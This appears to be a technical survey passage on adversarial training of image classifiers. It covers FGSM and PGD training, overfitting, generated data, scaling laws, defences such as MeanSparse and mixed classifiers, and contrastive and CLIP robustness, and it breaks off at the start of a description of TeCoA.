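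Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by adding variety to the perturbations. Plain FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only such perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every value of PGD's training perturbations out to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, the recommended random start and step give about the same l2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that plain step and no random start worked about as well (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping).

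A collapse cannot be detected from clean accuracy, which may even be higher afterwards. In 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM that had 87.16% accuracy on clean images, about five points more than their PGD-trained one, but only 0.01% under PGD. The collapse is still easy to detect, because PGD also succeeds on the training images. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stop training if accuracy under the attack suddenly drops. With this check, a plain FGSM run ended with 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

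GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

Here η is a random point in the ball and cos is the cosine similarity. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, and it keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to work. Clean accuracy matched that of 10-step PGD training. However, GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. Since FGSM training takes two passes per update, the total compute is comparable to that of PGD training with five steps.

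Whether one-step training collapses depends heavily on the perturbation radius. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all the methods compared were about equally robust up to 6/255, but plain FGSM training failed beyond that. Adding a random start extended the limit to 9/255, just above the customary 8/255, but robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger radii. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so the good ImageNet results of Wong and colleagues do not show that their method avoids collapse at larger radii.

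### Training at larger radii

PGD training can also fail at a large radius, for a different reason. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that on MNIST the training loss hardly fell at radii above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the attack settings made little difference. Training at 0.3 first and then continuing for five epochs at 0.4 solved the problem. The resulting network had 98% clean accuracy and 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, compared with 15% under the same attack for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the radius gradually during training worked about as well.

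They explain this by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. At small radii, the loss curves smoothly downwards along the straight line from the random starting weights to the final weights, but at large radii it doesn't, so gradient descent may never reach good weights. Starting from a network that is already robust at a smaller radius avoids the difficult part of the path.

On CIFAR-10 they started from a network trained at 8/255:

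| Training radius | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Continuing training to a radius of 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised robust accuracy at that radius by 14 points. The network trained at 32/255 is of little use, since guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The special start may not be necessary at 16/255, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 30.65% robust accuracy at that radius with ordinary 10-step PGD training, early stopping and a smaller network.

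The MNIST figures may be too high. Shaeiri and colleagues also succeeded in training networks at radii of 0.5 and above, where no classifier can be robust, so the attack used in that training must have missed the worst perturbations. The network trained at a radius of 0.4 reached 90% accuracy against a 200-step PGD attack, but a different kind of attack might lower that figure.

### Robust overfitting

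PGD training also overfits, but more slowly. In standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least does not fall, however long training lasts. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.

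| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Catastrophic overfitting happens within about an epoch, because the training attack stops working. In robust overfitting, the attack still works, and the network becomes increasingly resistant to it on the training images but not on new ones. GradAlign therefore does not prevent robust overfitting, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that robust test accuracy still fell slightly when they trained with it for more than 30 epochs.

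The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the weights from the best epoch. With early stopping, PGD training caught up with TRADES, reaching 57.7% robust accuracy against 56.6%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping can match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD training. Their evidence is strongest for TRADES, which they compared with PGD training in detail.

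The papers on free and fast training both compared their methods with a PGD-trained network that had about 46% robust accuracy. That network came from a long training run and had probably overfitted, which would have made the new methods look better by comparison.

Choosing the best epoch by its test accuracy can inflate that accuracy. Rice and colleagues checked for this by holding out 1,000 training images and choosing the epoch on those instead. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust test accuracy, only 0.2 points below the epoch chosen on the test set.

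No other single remedy did better than early stopping. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with weight decay, 51.2% with cutout, which hides a patch of each picture, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made robust accuracy decline more smoothly but also lowered its peak. Wider networks overfitted too, yet their best robust accuracy was higher, so overfitting is no reason to prefer a small network. Only extra unlabelled pictures combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs more data.

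### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Two later remedies act on the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing. Adversarial weight perturbation, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), attacks the weights as well as the pictures. If ρ(θ) is the adversarial training loss, the method minimises

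ρ(θ + v), where v is the change in the weights that raises ρ most

For each layer, the size of v is at most a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. Each update attacks the pictures, moves the weights by v in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the training gradient at the moved weights. Training then favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The hope is that replacing training pictures with test pictures will also hardly affect the loss.

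*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that networks at flatter minima tended to be more robust on test images. It reports that weight perturbation reduces robust overfitting but does not eliminate it, and cites evidence that weight averaging can also help. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that researchers still did not understand well why robust overfitting happens or which weight perturbations work.

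Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it to train all its robust networks, and *SORA* includes a version with eight repeats in its comparison. Plain FGSM training is now used mainly as a baseline that is expected to collapse. It is harder to say how common early stopping, weight averaging and weight perturbation are in the newest recipes. Robust overfitting is still a concern, though, and limiting it is one reason Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give less weight to the training examples with the highest loss.

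## From 2019: More data, larger models and the accuracy gap that remains

Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Researchers have since raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 53% to about 75%, mostly by training larger networks on far more images than the 50,000 in the dataset's training set.

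In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained a network by robust self-training, in which a standard classifier labelled 500,000 extra images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. RobustBench lists this network at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The TRADES network from the same year, trained without extra images, has 84.92% and 53.08%.

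*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows a cleaner comparison because it used one architecture, a WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra photographs. This network has 70 layers and 16 times as many filters as a basic residual network. The extra photographs raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. By contrast, raising the weight β in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

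### Why generated images help

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and RobustBench does not count such generated images as extra data. With 100 million of them, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly more than with real photographs, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.74%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model and half as many images, and the same architecture reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

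The generated images probably help by making memorisation harder, even though the generator was trained on the same 50,000 pictures and cannot add new facts about frogs or trucks. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. A network can hardly memorise 50 million pictures, so it has to learn rules that also hold for new ones. The generator also combines poses, colours and backgrounds in new ways, which gives the classifier examples between the original photographs.

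In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures directly. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and processes each square using information from all the others. The attack was PGD with 40 steps at 8/255.

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
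|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network in the last row trained on no real photographs, yet it classified 94.41% of the real test photographs correctly. The gain is probably larger than it would be for other networks, because transformers overfit small datasets easily and Wu and colleagues used the weights from the end of training instead of stopping early. Robust overfitting therefore probably lowered the figures in the first row.

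Extra data also helps small networks. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images to train a small residual network (PreActResNet-18) that reached 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% under AutoAttack. In a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues of methods for easing the trade-off, the same architecture had 81.11% and 50.09% when trained with adversarial weight perturbation, and 81.90% and 49.40% with another method, from 2023. The generated images made far more difference than the choice between those two methods.

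### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this approach can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + F)ˢ/Dᵇ + E(1 + F)ᵗ

L is the TRADES loss on the test set under attack, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and F is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. A perfect generator would have an FID of zero. The FIDs of the seven sets of generated pictures ranged from 35.54, which is poor, to 1.65. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted.

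The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images, which have a higher FID, raise the second and third terms. In the fitted formula, the third term is 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 at an FID of zero.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and number of pictures (D). Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The factor is large because the network applies each weight at many places in the picture and every update includes a ten-step attack. With good pictures, the best N and D grow at nearly the same rate. If computation increases a hundredfold, the network should be about 9 times as large and the number of pictures about 11 times as large.

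By this rule, Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They also trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million generated images and more computation. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and still leads the RobustBench ranking. These results are good evidence for the formula near the sizes it was fitted to.

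Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that, with perfect generated images, the robust accuracy of adversarial training would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

This second use is much less reliable. By their own rule for estimating compute, the runs used to fit the formula took between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandfold range. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the upper end of that range, so a small error in a fitted exponent would change it enormously.

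The existence of a ceiling is also partly an assumption. The formula includes a term that no amount of computation can remove, but one of the three fitting methods, a plain power law, has no such term. For images with an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their methods give similar results. The results are similar within the range of the data, but the methods differ on whether the loss ever stops falling.

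### Do the attacked pictures still match their labels?

Bartoldson and colleagues had a second reason to believe in a ceiling. AutoAttack made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 then classified the altered versions of these images. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, which was about a quarter lower than on the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 scored 44%.

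In some cases, the visible reason is that the attack erased the object or drew a different one, so that a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

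If people classified all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues present the agreement as support for both figures.

The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The formula predicts a network's accuracy when the attack targets that network. The human figure comes from pictures made to fool one network, and as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show how people would do if the attack targeted them. It also includes ordinary mistakes, since people got some of the unaltered pictures wrong. Under the study's own rule, 7.3% of the pictures are invalid, not 10%. Three people from one research team are also too few for a precise estimate.

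Even so, the pictures themselves are fairly convincing evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images show. This radius is usually justified on the grounds that people see no important difference, which is true of attacks on ordinary networks, whose perturbations look like faint noise. A robust network ignores most of that noise, so an attack has to change features that people also use to recognise objects. A perfect score under the usual definition of robustness is therefore probably impossible, although the exact ceiling is unknown.

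Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid pictures from the test, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid pictures only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on a different network would also produce different pictures, so each network would need its own list of invalid pictures.

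### A higher score from a different architecture

The scaling law describes WideResNets, and a different architecture has since done better. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, on 50 million generated images and reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in their full results table). They used fewer and slightly worse generated images than Bartoldson and colleagues did. Their network is not in the RobustBench ranking, so the organisers have not confirmed the score.

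| CIFAR-10 network | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
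| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues also found that the weight β matters much less with this much data. On a smaller transformer, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, raising β had increased robust accuracy by several points. Some of the trade-off they measured was probably due to a shortage of data.

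The transformer's accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the 94.78% of the standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison. That network is a smaller WideResNet, so the difference does not show that adversarial training no longer lowers accuracy. The proper comparison would be a ViT-L/2 given standard training on the same 50 million images, which the paper's tables do not include.

### MeanSparse and other additions to a trained network

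Some researchers have tried to improve a robust network after training instead. MeanSparse, from 2024, inserts an extra operation into an adversarially trained network. For each feature, meaning the output of one of the network's filters, it takes the average μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. It then replaces values a that are close to the average:

a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ kσ, and stays the same otherwise

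Small deviations from the average matter little for clean images, but an attacker can combine many of them into a large effect. Removing them should therefore weaken the attack while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. The researchers who proposed this operation added it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28% and clean accuracy was 93.60%.

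The improvement from MeanSparse disappeared under a better attack. The operation's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that relies on the gradient loses information. As with defences that round pixel values, the attacker can get around this by using the gradient of a smooth substitute. RobustBench now lists the lower scores from this attack next to the original ones. The last two columns of the table give accuracy with MeanSparse, and the third row comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

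| Network | Without MeanSparse | AutoAttack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the network ended up scoring lower with MeanSparse than without it, so MeanSparse had mainly made AutoAttack less effective. The results were similar for an earlier method that appended a different kind of layer to a robust network. The extended network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the attacker also used adversarial examples computed on the original network, which scored 66.56% by itself.

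*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes another addition of this kind and reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 4.99 points against a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. After MeanSparse, such gains need to be confirmed with an attack designed for the addition.

### Mixing a standard network with a robust one

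Mixed classifiers combine two networks, one accurate and one robust, by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − w) × standard network's probability + w × robust network's probability

Suppose w is 0.6, and an attack on a picture of a frog makes the standard network give truck 100%. If the robust network gives frog 90% and truck 5%, the mixture gives frog 54% and truck 43%, so the answer is still right. On a clean picture of a frog, the robust network might wrongly give truck 45% and frog 35%. If the standard network gives frog 99% and truck 1%, the mixture gives frog 61% and truck 27%, which corrects the error.

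Mixing works if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on a clean picture. With w at 0.6, even a completely fooled standard network cannot change the answer if the robust network's top class leads every other class by more than 0.4/0.6, or 67 percentage points. *MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts the robust network's logits before mixing so that confident answers count for more, which requires no further training. An earlier method trains a third network to set w for each picture.

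On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the best single network in the RobustBench ranking has 75.22% and 42.66%. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than one point lower. On CIFAR-10, it has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The user has to run two networks. But if a simple mixture can recover so much clean accuracy, the robust network had lost more than robustness required, which bears on whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

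### ImageNet: longer training and newer architectures

ImageNet already has over a million photographs, and progress there has come mainly from changes other than adding data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined heavy augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and colour shifts), longer training of up to 300 epochs, and a convolutional stem. Transformers and similar networks normally begin by cutting the picture into patches in a single step, which a convolutional stem replaces with several ordinary convolutional layers.

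The table gives figures from Croce and colleagues, with AutoAttack at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and XCiT and Swin are transformers.

| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, fast training, 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
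| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, 2023 | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| Swin-L, 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The training recipe clearly matters a great deal, though its effect is hard to separate from that of architecture. Swin-B, a medium-sized transformer, had 74.66% clean and 38.30% robust accuracy in a 2022 paper. A year later, the same architecture trained with a different recipe had 76.16% and 56.16%. According to Reznik and colleagues, the 2023 Swin-L was trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, against a PGD attack of only three steps.

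MIMIR, which first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, leads the ranking by 0.12 points, but this means little because it amounts to six of the 5,000 pictures in the standard ImageNet test. On a different sample of 1,000 pictures, the second-placed Swin-L had 62.3% robust accuracy instead of 59.56%. MeanSparse versions of these networks again score no higher than the originals, with the Swin-L version at 58.92%.

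### Does more ordinary data bring robustness?

All these networks trained on adversarial examples. If standard training on enough data also made networks robust, nobody would need to compute attacks during training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing networks, most of them well known, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a network gets wrong after the change:

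attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

By the formula, each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by about 3.2 points, taking it from about 36% to 23% over the whole range of training sets. A tenfold increase in network size is associated with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger networks tend to have larger training sets, so neither figure isolates one cause. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

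Zimmerli and colleagues covered parts of pictures with coloured patterns, added random noise and common corruptions, and used drawings and other renditions of the same objects. None of these changes was an l-infinity attack or used a network's gradients. The results show that scale helps somewhat against visible changes not tailored to the network, but they don't measure robustness to a white-box attacker at 4/255, against whom standard networks still misclassify almost every image.

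### How much clean accuracy is still missing?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with the published accuracy of the same architectures after standard training, or of similar architectures where he found no exact match. He also compared each robust network with the most accurate standard network of any kind. The table gives the average differences, in percentage points, for the three l-infinity rankings.

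| Dataset and radius | Robust networks | Difference from matched architecture | Exact matches only | Difference from best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) | −17.9 |

The matched comparison is more useful because the best standard networks also differ in architecture and often in training data. But across all four rankings, including one for l2 attacks, 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel uses the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, since all 30 matches are exact. The CIFAR-100 figure, which shrinks by 3.5 points when only exact matches count, is the least reliable. Some captions in the paper also contradict its tables.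 According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%, which fits the RobustBench data.

These averages describe a decade of research better than they describe the best current networks, because they include old and unusual entries, such as a small network built for formal proofs with 44.73% clean accuracy, and none from after 2024. The gap has narrowed over time. Bunzel gives a standard accuracy of 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network with the same architecture is 6.3 points lower, and Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 version is 3.6 points lower.

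However, the newer robust networks trained on millions of extra images, while the standard networks in the comparison mostly trained on the original dataset, often with older training methods. A standard network would also gain from extra images, so the true loss from adversarial training is probably larger than 3.6 points. Raghunathan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same extra images for both kinds of training, and found a gap of 4.6 points.

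## 2020–2022: Adversarial training reaches contrastive encoders and CLIP

All the robust classifiers described so far learned from labelled pictures, even when another network supplied some of the labels. In 2020, two research groups applied adversarial training to unlabelled pictures. They built on contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise that two altered copies of a picture come from the same original.

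### Learning from two views of one picture

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. It makes two random variants of each picture, called views, by cropping the picture, distorting its colours and blurring it. A network called the encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small second network, the projection head, turns that into another vector, z. Training compares these vectors by their cosine similarity:

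cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂)

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If s₊ is the similarity between a view and its partner, and each s₋ is its similarity to a view of some other picture in the batch, the contrastive loss is

−log( exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + sum of exp(s₋/τ) over the other views) )

The constant τ is a temperature, as in defensive distillation. The formula is a cross-entropy loss for a classification task in which the network must pick out a view's partner from a batch of other pictures. To do this well, the encoder has to ignore cropping and colour changes and represent what the picture shows.

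After training, researchers discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its output using labels. A ResNet-18 encoder trained with SimCLR reached 91.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, but only 0.63% under PGD at 8/255. Training it to ignore crops and colour changes had not made it robust to adversarial perturbations.

### Attacks that need no label

The usual attack raises the loss for the correct label, so it needs labelled images. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, instead used PGD steps on one view of an image to raise the contrastive loss. These steps move the view's vector away from that of the image's other view and towards those of other images, until the network confuses one image with another.

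Their training method, RoCL, then adds the attacked view to the set of matching views. One loss term pulls the clean view towards both its partner and its attacked version, and a second pulls the attacked version towards the partner. The table compares RoCL with supervised training on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD at 8/255. The last two rows differ only in how the final linear layer was trained.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD |
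|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with labels | 92.82% | 0.00% | 93.12% | 0.00% |
| PGD training, with labels | 81.63% | 44.50% | 84.03% | 46.76% |
| TRADES, with labels | 77.03% | 48.01% | 82.10% | 53.49% |
| RoCL, last layer trained on clean pictures | 83.71% | 40.27% | 85.99% | 43.56% |
| RoCL, last layer trained on attacked pictures | 80.43% | 47.69% | 80.79% | 45.33% |

An encoder trained without labels came within about four points of PGD training's robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the ResNet-18 encoder's robust accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%.

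Kim et al. also claim that RoCL outperforms PGD training once the last layer is trained on adversarial examples. This holds for ResNet-18 but not for ResNet-50, where TRADES also beats RoCL by eight points. The ResNet-18 result depends on a weak baseline, since Wong et al. and Rice et al. had both passed 50% robust accuracy with PGD training on that architecture.

Kim and colleagues also tried other losses for generating the training attacks. When the attacks maximised the squared distance between the two vectors, robust accuracy was 40.12%, almost the same as with the contrastive loss, and clean accuracy was 4.6 points higher. When the attacks targeted only the cosine similarity, robust accuracy was 9.30%.

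### Contrastive training as a first stage

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, used the same idea to pre-train a network before adversarial training with labels. They tried attacking both views of a picture, attacking only one, and training on a clean pair and an attacked pair together, which they called "dual stream". The dual stream worked best. It keeps separate batch-normalisation settings for clean and attacked pictures, because the two produce different statistics inside the network.

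They then trained the network with TRADES, using a weight β of 6. Compared with starting from random weights, the contrastive first stage raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.90% to 82.19% and its accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 52.82%. The gains on a wide residual network were smaller, at 0.8 and 1.3 points.

The contrastive stage helped far more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of only 500 training pictures (1%) and used a standard network trained on those to label the rest. Adversarial training on the whole set then gave 41.88% clean and 30.46% robust accuracy without the contrastive stage, and 75.66% and 50.67% with it. The second pair is close to what TRADES achieved from random weights with all 50,000 labels. A robust network can therefore learn much of what it needs from the pictures alone, which fits the finding that extra unlabelled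 pictures help.

Contrastive training also produces encoders that work better on other datasets. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) compares encoders that were trained adversarially on one dataset and then given a new last layer, trained on clean pictures, for CIFAR-10. When the first dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, the encoder trained with labels had 32.3% clean and 13.1% robust accuracy, while the contrastive encoder had 77.4% and 15.0%. Adversarial training on one fixed list of classes had made the encoder less useful for other classes, a problem that became central once researchers tried to make CLIP robust.

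### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP learns from images and their captions instead of from two views of the same image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence.

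Take a batch of N pictures with their captions, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j. As Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write it, the training loss is the average over the batch of

−½ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model matches picture i to its own caption among the N captions, and the second measures how well it matches the caption to its picture. This is the same contrastive loss as before, with a caption in place of the second view.

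The trained pair can classify images into classes chosen after training. One writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and passes the prompts through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the classifier is trained on no labelled examples from the target dataset. OpenAI tested it on over 30 datasets and found CLIP much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy. This robustness is to changes in the kind of image, such as sketches instead of photographs, not to adversarial attacks.

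### An ordinary classifier inside CLIP

Zero-shot classification looks different from the classifiers discussed so far, but for an attacker it is nearly the same. Once someone has chosen the prompts, their text vectors never change. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that the image encoder then defines a classifier whose logits are the cosine similarities:

f_k(x) = cos(image vector of x, text vector of class k)

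If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity between an image and a text is a weighted sum of the entries in the image's vector, with the entries in the text vector as the weights. The text vectors therefore act as the last layer of an ordinary network, so an attacker can use PGD or AutoAttack unchanged.

CLIP divides the cosines by τ (for example, 0.01) before the softmax because they only range from −1 to 1. Without that division, even a perfect match could not get a probability above about 0.7% in a task with 1,000 classes.

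| Prompt | Cosine before | Probability before | Cosine after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.21 | 0.7% |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.26 | 99.2% |
| "a photo of a truck" | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.19 | 0.09% |

The attack raises the loss from 0.05 to 5.01 and changes the answer to "dog", although no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.06. The angle between the picture's vector and the text vector for "cat" grows only from 74.3 to 77.9 degrees. The correct class starts with only a small lead, so an attacker does not have to move the picture's vector far.

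### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, asked whether CLIP could become robust on datasets it had never been trained to resist attacks on. Training it again from scratch with attacks would have been very expensive, so they fine-tuned it, which means continuing to train the finished network briefly on a smaller dataset. They called their method text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA:

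1. Write a prompt for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compute its text vector. These vectors stay fixed.
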